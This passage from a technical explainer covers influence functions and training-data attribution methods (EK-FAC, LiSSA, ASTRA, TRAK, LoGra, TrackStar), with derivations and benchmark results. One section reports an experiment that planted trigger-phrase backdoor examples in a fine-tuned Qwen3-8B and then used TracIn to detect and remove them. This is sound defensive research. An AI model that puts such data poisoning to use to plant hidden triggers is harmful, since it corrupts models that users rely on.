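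These scores varied widely when the whole experiment was repeated with other seeds, although the methods had similar scores within each repetition. The paper suggests that the score may be unreliable, or that influence functions may miss the true effect of individual examples. Seed noise is another possible cause, since the experiment used only one retrained model per subset. As written in the paper, the formula also ranks the queries within each retrained model instead of the retrained models for each query, so the scores may not be comparable with those reported elsewhere.

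The method did worse on language. For a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the average scores were 0.22 for EK-FAC, 0.20 for the gradient dot product and 0.11 for the Bayesian method, even after a wide search for good sampler settings. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of sampling. Choosing $\beta$ and $\gamma$ is a more fundamental problem than ordinary tuning, because they are part of the definition of the distribution, and nobody yet knows how to choose them well. Their ratio $\gamma/(N\beta)$ corresponds to the damping $\lambda$.

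The evidence for larger models covers speed but not accuracy. With 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. Most of EK-FAC's running time goes to a preparation step that can be reused for later queries, so a comparison with few queries favours the Bayesian method. The benchmark drew 2,000 samples, each requiring a forward pass over every sequence. Scoring an entire pretraining corpus this way would take hundreds of times as much computation as training the model once, assuming a forward pass takes about a third as much as a training step.

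The table of losses can hold a separate entry for each token, so the same samples give the influence between every pair of tokens. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, "She" was strongly linked to the French "elle", and "3" to "three". The method also works for any differentiable architecture, whereas EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers.

The two methods sometimes give opposite results about whether an example helps. For a photograph of a lemon, the Bayesian method rated training images of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC rated them as harmful. The paper speculates that both results could be right at different scales, because oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another.

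### Rankings under different questions

Such disagreements can arise even when both estimates are accurate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define influence by three choices: the quantity measured, the change made to the example, and the training process that follows. They changed one choice at a time using a regularised logistic regression trained on images of clothing. This model has a single optimum, so there is no seed noise. They repeated the comparisons on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

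The table shows how much rankings of the same training examples agree. It uses Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Rankings compared | Logistic regression | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the query and its hard margin | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Loss on the query and its logit | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Removing the example and adding 0.1 times its loss | 0.77 | 0.06 |
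| One gradient step and five steps | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| One gradient step and the influence formula | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The logit is the network's raw score for the correct label, and the hard margin is that score minus the highest score for any other label. The last row matters most for choosing a method. A gradient dot product approximates the effect of one extra training step on an example, while the influence formula approximates the effect of training to a new optimum. The two methods' rankings were almost unrelated even in the convex model, where both effects can be computed exactly.

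The near-zero agreement between removal and extra weight in the network is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues adjusted the signs so that both scores should agree on whether an example helps, but the scores agreed for only 5% to 11% of the examples. Unrelated scores would be expected to agree about half the time. This could happen if the network had not converged and further training improved it in both cases, because the adjustment would then give the same improvement opposite signs. If so, the comparison reflects incomplete training more than a difference between removing an example and giving it extra weight.

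The choice of measured quantity also affected a practical search for harmful data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which paired a trigger phrase in a particular context with a wrong answer. They searched for these 500 examples with TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products over several checkpoints saved during training. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is 1 when all the harmful examples come first and about 0.1 for a random order.

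| Measured quantity | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Logit of the answer | 0.87 |
| Loss on the whole response | 0.48 |
| Loss on the explanation only | 0.10 |

Removing the top tenth of the ranking by answer logit and retraining reduced the trigger's success rate from 81% to about 5%, as low as directly removing all 500 harmful examples did.

Measuring the answer's logit did not always work best. When Li and colleagues planted mismatched explanations instead, measuring the loss on the explanation worked better. In a search for mislabelled images, replacing the loss with the logit raised TracIn's average precision from 0.35 to 0.60 but lowered that of LiSSA, the iterative solver for the influence formula, from 0.54 to 0.42. They could compare these choices because they had planted the bad examples. A developer who doesn't know which examples are harmful would have to remove the top-ranked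 candidates and retrain to test the ranking.

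## Approximating the inverse curvature of a large model

A layer that turns 4,096 input numbers into 4,096 output numbers has 16.8 million weights, so its curvature matrix has about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take more than a petabyte, and a large language model has hundreds of weight matrices about this size. Computing influence requires only the damped inverse applied to the query's gradient $v$, which is $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$, not the matrix itself.

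There are two main ways to approximate this product. An iterative solver improves a rough answer step by step, using products of the curvature matrix with a vector. A structured approximation replaces the matrix with one that is easy to invert. For example, K-FAC uses two factors with 33.6 million entries in total for the layer above.

### Products without the matrix

The Gauss-Newton Hessian is built from the derivatives $J_i$ of the outputs on example $i$ and the curvature $H_{y,i}$ of the loss with respect to those outputs. Its product with a vector is

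$$Gv = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N J_i^\top\big(H_{y,i}\,(J_i v)\big).$$

Computing $Gv$ from right to left avoids forming $G$. The first step computes $J_i v$, the rate at which the outputs on example $i$ change as the parameters move along $v$. Multiplying by $H_{y,i}$ gives another vector with one entry per output. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, then multiplies by $J_i^\top$. The calculation stores only a few vectors the length of the parameter list, but each product takes at least as much computation as a gradient. An exact product requires a pass over the whole training set, while a mini-batch (a small random sample) gives a noisy estimate.

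### Conjugate gradient

Solving $(G+\lambda I)x = v$ is equivalent to finding the lowest point of

$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top(G+\lambda I)x - v^\top x,$$

because the gradient of $q$ is zero exactly where the equation holds. Ordinary gradient descent on $q$ is slow when some directions are much steeper than others. The conjugate gradient method chooses each new direction so that moving along it does not undo the progress made along earlier ones. Without rounding errors, it finishes in at most as many steps as there are distinct curvatures.

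Suppose there are only two directions, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 after damping, and the query's gradient has a component of 1 along each. Multiplying the gradient by the exact inverse curvature gives 1 along the steep direction and 100 along the flat one. Conjugate gradient finds this result in two steps.

Conjugate gradient is often the first choice for large systems of equations of this kind, but Grosse and colleagues note that influence calculations for neural networks seldom use it because each step has to use the same matrix, which requires a full pass over the training data. With a different mini-batch at each step, the search directions are no longer conjugate. The method also has to start again for every query.

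### LiSSA

Koh and Liang used LiSSA (short for linear time stochastic second-order algorithm) because it works with mini-batches. It is based on the geometric series for the inverse of a number $c$,

$$\frac{1}{c} = \alpha\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(1-\alpha c)^j.$$

The same series holds for a matrix, and LiSSA builds it up one term at a time. It starts with $r_0 = v$ and repeats

$$r_j = v + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde G_j+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1},$$

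where $\tilde G_j$ is an estimate of $G$ from a new mini-batch. After many steps, $\alpha r_j$ approaches $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$. The recursion converges if $\alpha$ times the largest damped curvature is at most 1 for every mini-batch.

This condition explains why LiSSA is slow. The steepest direction limits $\alpha$, and the flattest direction then determines how many steps are needed. In the example with two directions, $\alpha$ can be at most 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the steep component is correct immediately, but each new term in the flat component is only 1% smaller than the last. The flat component should be 100, but it is 63 after 100 terms and 99 after 500. Real networks can have a much wider range of curvatures, and LiSSA often needs thousands of steps for each query.

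Stopping early has nearly the same effect as adding damping. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* shows that after $J$ terms the result is approximately

$$\Big(G+\big(\lambda+\tfrac{1}{\alpha J}\big)I\Big)^{-1}v.$$

The extra damping mostly shrinks the flat directions, which the same paper found essential for good estimates. LiSSA's linear datamodeling score (LDS) was also very sensitive to $\alpha$, whose best value ranged from 1 on MNIST to 0.01 on CIFAR-10. In some published comparisons, influence functions computed with LiSSA did worse than a plain gradient dot product, possibly in part because the solves had not converged.

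### Arnoldi's low-rank method

Conjugate gradient and LiSSA repeat all their work for each query. Andrea Schioppa and colleagues avoided this in 2022 with a method that Walter Arnoldi published in 1951. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the curvature matrix, removing from each result the part that lies along earlier ones. Restricting the full matrix to the space of these vectors gives a small matrix that is easy to analyse. The strongest directions of the small matrix approximate the steepest directions of the full one. Keeping only these directions in the sum used earlier to explain damping gives an approximation of the influence.

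Once the directions are known, each query needs only a projection and a short sum. But each direction contains one number per parameter, so storing 100 directions for a model with a billion parameters takes 100 billion numbers. The method also discards all other directions. In the example above, keeping only the steep direction gives 1 and 0 instead of 1 and 100. The largest models Schioppa and colleagues analysed were vision transformers with 300 million parameters, which remained the largest analysed with influence functions until 2023.

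### K-FAC

James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) in 2015 to speed up training. K-FAC relies on the simple form of a layer's gradient. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give the output $s = Wa$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $s$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $g_i a_j$.

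For a model with a softmax output, like a language model, the Gauss-Newton Hessian equals the average product of such gradients when the labels are sampled from the model's own predictions. The curvature entry for the weights $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$ is therefore $\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k\, a_j a_l]$. Using the true labels would give a different matrix with less favourable properties.

K-FAC makes two independence assumptions:

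1. Gradients in different layers are uncorrelated. The curvature matrix then splits into one block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately.
2. Within a layer, the inputs are independent of the gradients at the output, so $\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k\, a_j a_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l]$.

The second assumption replaces the layer's block with the Kronecker product $A\otimes S$, where $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $S = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. This product contains every entry of $A$ multiplied by every entry of $S$, but nobody has to write it out. If $V$ is the layer's part of the query's gradient, arranged in the shape of the weight matrix, then the inverse applied to it is

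$$S^{-1}\,V\,A^{-1}.$$

The two inversions are needed only once per model. Each query then takes two matrix multiplications per layer. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, these multiplications take about as much arithmetic as running 8,192 tokens forward through it.

The second assumption can give the wrong curvature even for a single weight. Suppose the input $a$ and the output gradient $g$ both have size 1 on half of the examples and are both 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of $a^2g^2$, which is 0.5. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $g^2$ and gets 0.25, so without damping the estimated influence is twice as large as it should be.

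### EK-FAC

Thomas George and colleagues corrected this kind of error in 2018 with eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC. The eigenvectors of a curvature matrix are a set of perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. K-FAC calculates its eigenvalues by multiplying those of $A$ by those of $S$. A layer has only as many eigenvalues as weights, so it is affordable to measure each one directly. The calculation has four steps:

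1. Run a sample of the training data through the model and average $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ to get $A$ and $S$.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of both, as the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$.
3. Express the layer's gradients in these directions and average their squares. This gives the fitted eigenvalues, $\Lambda_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_S^\top\, g a^\top Q_A)_{ij}^2\big]$.
4. For each query, compute $Q_S^\top V Q_A$, divide each entry by $\Lambda_{ij}+\lambda$, and rotate the result back by multiplying by $Q_S$ on the left and $Q_A^\top$ on the right.

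In the example with one weight, step 3 gives the correct curvature of 0.5. In a larger layer, EK-FAC corrects the curvature along K-FAC's directions but keeps those directions. If the directions are wrong, the fitted eigenvalues can't fully correct the error. Damping is easy to include because it only adds $\lambda$ to each eigenvalue. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue.

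Refitting the eigenvalues is especially useful for language models. A weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in a sequence, and the curvature depends on how correlated the terms are. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the curvature is 512 times that of a single token if the terms are independent, and $512^2$ times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues expect directions related to grammatical roles to be closer to the independent case, and directions related to a document's overall topic to have long-range correlations. A single correction factor would therefore be wrong for some directions. Grosse and colleagues instead fit $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, then fit the eigenvalues using the gradient of the whole sequence.

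EK-FAC needs more memory than K-FAC because it stores the fitted eigenvalues as well as the two sets of eigenvectors. For the square layer, this comes to 50.3 million numbers, three times the number of weights in the layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, it is more than five times the number of weights. To make EK-FAC fit in memory for a model with 52 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues split each factor into two independent blocks. This slightly lowered the correlation with the full version on a smaller model.

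The main costs and errors of the five methods are as follows, for the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs.

| Method | Numbers stored | Work for each query | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | A few vectors of 16.8 million | Many passes over the training data | Stopping early |
| LiSSA | A few vectors of 16.8 million | Often thousands of mini-batch products | Stopping early and sampling noise |
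| Arnoldi, 100 directions | 1.7 billion | One projection | Discarded directions |
| K-FAC | 33.6 million | Two matrix multiplications | Both independence assumptions |
| EK-FAC | 50.3 million | Four matrix multiplications and a division | Separate layers and approximate directions |

### The 2023 tests of EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions. They compared its estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes how a trained model would adjust to one example while staying close to its old predictions and parameters. They trained small networks on two regression datasets and three image datasets. For each of ten test points per dataset, they optimised the PBRF for 500 random training examples and measured the Pearson correlation between the results and the influence estimates. They did the same for LiSSA and the gradient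 dot product.

EK-FAC and LiSSA had similar correlations with the PBRF on every dataset, and both did better than the gradient dot product. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster over the ten test points, even including the time to fit its factors, because LiSSA had to solve a new system for each test point. For a single query, EK-FAC's speed advantage would be smaller.

They repeated the comparison on a language model with 810 million parameters, using five queries, and got the same ranking of methods. This evidence is weaker because, at this size, they could only approximate the PBRF itself, by running many steps of an ordinary optimiser. They did not check the estimates for their larger models, of up to 52 billion parameters, against the PBRF.

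They also compared the training sequences that each method ranked highest for the 810-million-parameter model. In one query, the phrase "the Consumer Price Index" completed a sentence about how inflation is measured. Out of 100,000 training sequences, EK-FAC's top result was a passage on Social Security that mentions this index, while the gradient dot product's was a text about airbags and damaged cars. The Social Security passage looks more relevant, but a sequence can look relevant without having changed the prediction.

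All their influence estimates for language models cover only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, along with the embeddings and normalisation parameters. They chose the MLP layers because these contain most of the parameters and because earlier work had located factual knowledge there. They expected to miss some patterns of influence, because a training example could also change which earlier tokens a model attends to, and the estimates include such changes only if they also show up in the MLP weights.

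### Which approximation costs most

An estimate that agrees with the PBRF may not agree with retraining, and a more accurate curvature matrix might not improve predictions of retraining. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using networks small enough for an exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each network and training length, they trained 5,000 more models, 50 on each of 100 random halves of the data, to compute the LDS.

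They compared five matrices, adding one approximation at a time: the exact Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian with separate layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. To measure the error of an approximation $\hat H$, they applied its inverse to a training gradient $v$, multiplied by the true Hessian, and checked how close the result was to $v$:

$$\frac{\|H\hat H^{-1}v - v\|^2}{\|v\|^2}.$$

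More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS, with the exact Hessian at or near the top and K-FAC at the bottom. The differences narrowed as training went on. For an eight-layer network, the table shows how much each approximation contributed to the total increase in error and drop in LDS between the exact Hessian and K-FAC.

| Approximation added | Error, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
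|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton Hessian | 4% | 0% | 72% | 5% |
| Separate layers | 7% | 8% | 13% | 47% |
| K-FAC's directions, refitted eigenvalues (EK-FAC) | 30% | 51% | −2% | 9% |
| K-FAC's own eigenvalues | 60% | 41% | 18% | 39% |

The approximation that added the most error to the matrix did not always harm predictions the most. After 10 epochs, using K-FAC's eigenvalues caused most of the matrix error, but switching to the Gauss-Newton Hessian caused most of the LDS loss. After 1,000 epochs, the Gauss-Newton Hessian was almost equivalent to the exact Hessian for prediction, and ignoring the curvature between layers caused the largest part of the LDS loss. Hong and colleagues attribute most of both the matrix error and the loss of influence quality to K-FAC's eigenvalues. Their figures support this for the matrix error in most settings, but the eigenvalues never accounted for more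 than 46% of the LDS loss.

For large language models, the most important open question is probably the effect of ignoring curvature between layers, since EK-FAC already corrects the eigenvalues. In these experiments, as networks got deeper, this curvature increased strongly and K-FAC's directions matched the true ones less well. Large language models have far more than eight layers. However, theoretical work suggests that curvature between layers becomes relatively small when a model has many output classes, and a language model has tens of thousands, one for each token. The proofs cover only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialisation.

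Hong and colleagues also departed from normal practice when inverting the matrices, using no damping and ignoring all directions whose curvature was below $10^{-4}$ in magnitude. Damping makes the inverses of different matrices more alike, so the gaps between methods could be smaller in ordinary use.

### ASTRA

EK-FAC is fast, but running it for longer cannot remove its errors. LiSSA can get as close to the exact answer as the available computation allows, but it takes too many steps. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) combines them in a method called ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC as a preconditioner, meaning a rough inverse that makes all directions converge at a similar speed. Let $P$ be the EK-FAC approximation and $\tilde\lambda$ the damping added to it. The update is

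$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\Big[(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)\,x_k - v\Big].$$

The bracket measures how far the current answer is from solving the equation on a new mini-batch, and the EK-FAC inverse turns that into a correction. If the solver starts at zero with $\alpha = 1$ and $\tilde\lambda = \lambda$, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer. Later steps correct that answer's errors because they use the actual Gauss-Newton Hessian, which includes the curvature between layers.

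The flat direction in the earlier example had a damped curvature of 0.01 and an exact answer of 100. Suppose EK-FAC estimates this curvature as 0.0125. The first step gives 80, the second 96 and the third 99.2, whereas plain LiSSA needed 500 terms to reach 99. A real solver must take smaller steps because its mini-batches are noisy. In the experiments, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. The same value of $\alpha$ worked best in all four settings where the paper compared ASTRA's convergence with LiSSA's.

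The experiments compared ASTRA with EK-FAC on regression and image networks, and on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Both methods used the same damping, so any difference came from the quality of the solution. ASTRA had a higher LDS in almost all settings. Its LDS was about 0.5 in many of them, and often about 0.6 when scores were averaged over models trained with different seeds. The improvement was largest for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the averaged ASTRA scores had an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. For convolutional layers, EK-FAC requires additional assumptions about how gradients vary across an image, and ASTRA corrects the resulting errors.

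Averaging over seeds helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC, possibly because EK-FAC makes similar errors in each model. Averaging reduces the effect of differences between training runs but doesn't remove errors the runs share.

The extra steps are practical if there are few queries. For GPT-2, each query used 300 steps of 16 sequences, or 4,800 sequences in total, slightly more than one pass over the 4,656 training sequences. A search of the whole training set needs a gradient for every example anyway. When many queries share those gradients, ASTRA's steps make up a larger part of the total computation, because each query needs its own steps. The GPT-2 test covered only MLP layers and a small fine-tuning set, so it doesn't measure how accurate ASTRA is for a large pretrained model.

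### Influence across pretraining and fine-tuning

Most people use language models that have been fine-tuned after pretraining, but the usual influence formula covers only one training objective. Grosse and colleagues studied replies from a fine-tuned assistant but calculated influence using smaller models that had only been pretrained. Their estimates therefore concern how pretraining made a model able to give a reply, not why fine-tuning made the assistant prefer it.

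A multi-stage influence function follows the effect of a pretraining example through fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning minimises a loss $F$ while a penalty keeps the parameters near the pretrained ones. If $\theta^p(\epsilon)$ are the pretrained parameters after one pretraining example's weight changes, the fine-tuned parameters are

$$\theta^f(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; F(\theta)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\theta^p(\epsilon)\|^2.$$

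At the minimum, $\nabla F(\theta^f)+\mu(\theta^f-\theta^p)=0$. Let $H_F$ be the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss there. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

$$\frac{d\theta^f}{d\epsilon} = \mu\,(H_F+\mu I)^{-1}\frac{d\theta^p}{d\epsilon}.$$

The last factor is the ordinary influence of the example on the pretrained parameters. Each query therefore needs two inverse products, one with the fine-tuning curvature and one with the pretraining curvature. Along a direction with fine-tuning curvature $\sigma$, a fraction $\mu/(\sigma+\mu)$ of the pretraining effect remains. If $\sigma$ is nine times $\mu$, only 10% remains, because the fine-tuning data largely determine the parameters in that direction. If $\sigma$ is a tenth of $\mu$, 91% remains.

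In 2025, Bao and colleagues published a multi-stage influence function for large language models that uses EK-FAC to trace a fully fine-tuned model's outputs to its pretraining data. Any such method requires a realistic description of fine-tuning, and the penalty above is only a rough one. Fine-tuning often stops after a limited number of steps without any explicit penalty, so the final parameters depend partly on the optimiser's path. Grosse and colleagues expected this to make fine-tuning harder to analyse, because fine-tuning data leave many parameters undetermined and current influence methods do not model which values the optimiser tends to give them.

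### What better curvature can and cannot fix

The jump from 0.25 to 0.6 on CIFAR-10 suggests that some of the poor results blamed on influence functions came from inaccurate inverses. Bae and colleagues found that solver error was small in most of their networks, but they used LiSSA, so their result doesn't measure the errors that EK-FAC adds. A better solver can correct those errors for any layers it includes. Extending the calculation to attention layers would also recover some influence that MLP-only estimates miss.

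Even an exact inverse gives only the initial slope of the PBRF. It doesn't account for the curvature lost when a large group of examples is removed, or for a new run settling near a different minimum. Accordingly, ASTRA's scores levelled off well below 1 even after the solver had converged. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the LDS of the exact Hessian also fell as the networks became deeper.

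The Gauss-Newton Hessian also can't describe learning that depends on several weight matrices changing together, such as the formation of circuits. Grosse and colleagues point to an approximation by Nikita Dhawan and colleagues that doesn't treat the network's outputs as linear in the parameters, but in 2023 it worked only for MLPs with one type of activation function.

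## Scoring very large training sets

EK-FAC makes the inverse-curvature product practical to compute, but the influence formula also needs a gradient for every training example being scored. Computing these gradients for a whole corpus takes about as much work as one pass of training. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, note that this often costs more than a million dollars for a large language model. A simple implementation would recompute all the gradients for each query.

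Storing the gradients for reuse is no easier. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes 14 GB at two bytes per number, and a million take 14 petabytes. Grosse and colleagues found that loading full gradients from disk is slower than computing them again. If each gradient could be compressed to 4,096 numbers, a million would take about 8 GB, and gradients for all 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take about 32 TB.

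Researchers have tried scoring fewer training examples, reusing each gradient for many queries, compressing the gradients, and scoring without gradients. Most of these methods leave out the minus sign in the influence formula, so a high score means that giving the example more weight should lower the query's loss.

### Filtering and query batching

Grosse and colleagues first tried keeping only the training sequences that share words with the query, using a version of TF-IDF, a standard scoring rule in text search. A token that appears in $n$ of the corpus's $C$ documents has a weight of roughly $\log(C/n)$, so a token found in 1% of documents has a weight of 4.6 and one found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. A document's score is the total weight of the query tokens it contains. The researchers computed gradients for only the 10,000 top-scoring sequences per query.

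This filter removes any training text that expresses the query's idea in different words or another language, however influential. Grosse and colleagues were particularly interested in such abstract connections. Filtering also makes queries hard to compare, since two queries may have different influential sequences only because the filter passed different candidates.

Their alternative is query batching, which works because a training example's gradient is the same for every query. They multiply many query gradients by the inverse curvature and keep the results in memory. Then they compute each training gradient, take its inner product with all the stored results, and discard that training gradient.

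Hundreds of query gradients can fit in memory if each layer's part is approximated by a matrix of rank 32, which is stored as two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces 16.8 million numbers to 262,144. On a model with 52 billion parameters, the compression had a negligible effect on the influence estimates.

Batching removes the filter's bias but requires computing many more gradients. Grosse and colleagues estimated from the distribution of influence scores that, for most queries, they would need to scan about 5 million unfiltered sequences to find ten as influential as the filter's top ten. They scanned at least 10 million, only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. Each new batch of queries requires another scan.

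### Random projection and TRAK

A stored index avoids repeating the scan if the gradients are small enough to keep. Random projection shrinks each gradient $g$ to $k$ numbers by multiplying it by a matrix $P$ with $k$ rows of random numbers, where $k$ is far smaller than the number of parameters. If the entries of $P$ are independent with mean 0 and variance $1/k$, the inner product of two projected gradients equals, on average, the inner product of the original gradients. For two perpendicular gradients of length 1, the typical error is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or about 0.016 when $k$ is 4,096.

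That error is small for one pair but matters in a large search. Among a million training examples unrelated to the query, the largest error would be around 0.08. An example whose true inner product with the query is 0.05 could therefore rank below unrelated ones.

TRAK, the method for which Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), uses random projection to turn a neural network into a small logistic regression. It has five steps:

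1. Replace the network's output with its linear approximation at the trained parameters. For a classifier that gives the correct label probability $p$, the output is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The usual loss, $-\log p$, is then exactly the loss of a logistic regression whose input features are the gradient of this output.
2. Project each gradient to $k$ numbers, written $\phi_i$ for training example $i$ and $\phi_q$ for the query.
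3. Score each training example with a simplified Newton step for logistic regression. With the projected training gradients as the rows of $\Phi$, the score is $\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$. Park and colleagues drop the leverage correction because it made little difference in their tests.
4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the gradient part and the factor $1-p_i$ separately before multiplying them.
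5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, setting the smallest to exactly zero. Cross-validation on the LDS chooses the amount.

Training on random subsets in step 4 also helps with duplicates, because some of the models have seen only one of the copies.

Park and colleagues applied TRAK to ImageNet classifiers, image-text models and a language model with 300 million parameters. In the LDS tests, which covered image classifiers and a fine-tuned language model, TRAK did about as well as datamodels while using, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. TRAK requires training several models, which is a serious obstacle when the models are large language models. Checkpoints from a single training run can replace some of the separately trained models.

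For large models, the projection also takes a lot of memory and computation. Choe and colleagues calculate that for a model with 8 billion parameters and $k$ of about 4,000, the random matrix alone would take up 128 TB. TRAK uses specialised GPU code to avoid storing the matrix, but multiplying by it can still take more computation than computing the gradient.

### LoGra's layerwise projection

Choe and colleagues solve this problem with LoGra, which projects the two parts of a layer's gradient before combining them. Each token $t$ adds a product $d_t a_t^\top$ to the gradient of a weight matrix, where $a_t$ is the layer's input and $d_t$ the gradient at its output. LoGra projects the inputs with a small matrix $P_{\text{in}}$ and the output gradients with another, $P_{\text{out}}$, and computes

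$$\sum_t (P_{\text{out}}d_t)(P_{\text{in}}a_t)^\top.$$

This equals the full gradient multiplied by $P_{\text{out}}$ on the left and $P_{\text{in}}^\top$ on the right, but it can be computed without forming the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, projecting to a 64 by 64 matrix requires two projection matrices with 524,288 entries in total. An ordinary random projection to 4,096 numbers would need 69 billion entries. For the whole 8-billion-parameter model, Choe and colleagues give the size of the projection matrices as about 1 GB.

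LoGra works in three steps:

1. Attach a small branch to each layer that applies $P_{\text{in}}$, then a small matrix of zeros, then the transpose of $P_{\text{out}}$. The zeros leave the model's outputs unchanged, and the gradient of that small matrix is the projected gradient.
2. Run the training data through the model once, saving the projected gradients and estimating the curvature in the projected space.
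3. For each query, compute its projected gradient, multiply by the inverse curvature and take inner products with the stored gradients.

The projection matrices can be random or follow the steepest directions that K-FAC finds. Choe and colleagues justify discarding the flat directions by noting that damping already shrinks their contribution. If training gradients vary along a direction in proportion to its curvature $\sigma$, that direction's typical contribution is proportional to $\sigma/(\sigma+\lambda)$, which is small when $\sigma$ is well below $\lambda$. This argument depends on large damping, because with little damping flat directions contribute almost as much as steep ones, and discarding them could lose accuracy.

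The largest test used Llama3-8B-Instruct and a dataset of one billion tokens. LoGra made up to 6,500 times as many comparisons per second as EK-FAC, largely because it read stored gradients instead of recomputing them, and it used a fifth as much GPU memory. Choe and colleagues retrained only small models to test LoGra's accuracy. For Llama, they checked whether the highest-ranked texts resembled the model's output, which is much weaker evidence of accuracy.

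### TrackStar and normalised scores

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues extended this kind of index to a full pretraining corpus in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They trained language models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, a web dataset of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages and documents. Their method, TrackStar, compared each query with all 365 million examples without filtering them by word overlap. The computation it requires grows in proportion to the size of the model and of the dataset.

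TrackStar computes a vector for each training example and query as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss and divide each entry by the square root of its typical squared size, which the optimiser already tracks during training.
2. Project each layer's gradient from both sides, as LoGra does.
3. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is a Gauss-Newton estimate of the curvature in the projected space. $R$ combines gradients from the training data with gradients from the kind of query under study, so it reduces the weight of features that all such queries share, such as a common sentence template.
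4. Divide the vector by its length.

The score is the inner product of the query's vector and the training example's. Because of the last step, it always lies between −1 and 1.

Researchers normalise scores because examples with very large gradients can otherwise rank highly for almost every query. A gradient can be large because the model fits the example badly, or because the text is long and its loss sums over many tokens. Chang and colleagues note that C4 texts tend to produce larger gradients than the short factual sentences they also studied, because the C4 texts are longer.

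Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), the curvature is the same in every direction, and two training examples have gradients (10, 10) and (1, 0). Their inner products with the query are 10 and 1, but dividing each by the length of the training example's gradient gives scores of 0.71 and 1. This reverses the ranking, although the formula predicts that removing the first example would have ten times the effect of removing the second.

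Normalisation changes the counterfactual. Let $H$ be the damped curvature matrix and $g_i$ the example's gradient. Extra weight $\epsilon$ on the example moves the parameters by $-\epsilon H^{-1}g_i$. In the quadratic approximation, this raises the damped training objective by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\,g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i.$$

To disturb the model equally with every example, we would have to choose $\epsilon$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i}$. The predicted effect on a query with gradient $g_q$ is then proportional to

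$$\frac{g_q^\top H^{-1}g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i}}.$$

Elnaz Barshan and colleagues proposed scores of this kind in 2020 and called them relative influence. The scores measure the effect on the query per unit of disturbance to the model, instead of per unit of data weight. This makes them useful for finding training text specifically related to a query, but their sum no longer estimates the effect of removing a group of training examples.

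Dividing by the length of the query's vector as well stops queries with large gradients from dominating an average over many queries, though it doesn't change the ranking for a single query. But normalising both vectors makes every example's self-influence equal to 1, so self-influence can no longer help find mislabelled data.

### LoRIF's low-rank storage

More accurate projections need more numbers per example, which makes the index larger and slower to read. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured the reading time for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with 233,000 training sequences. LoGra took 211 seconds to answer 487 queries and spent 96% of that time loading stored gradients.

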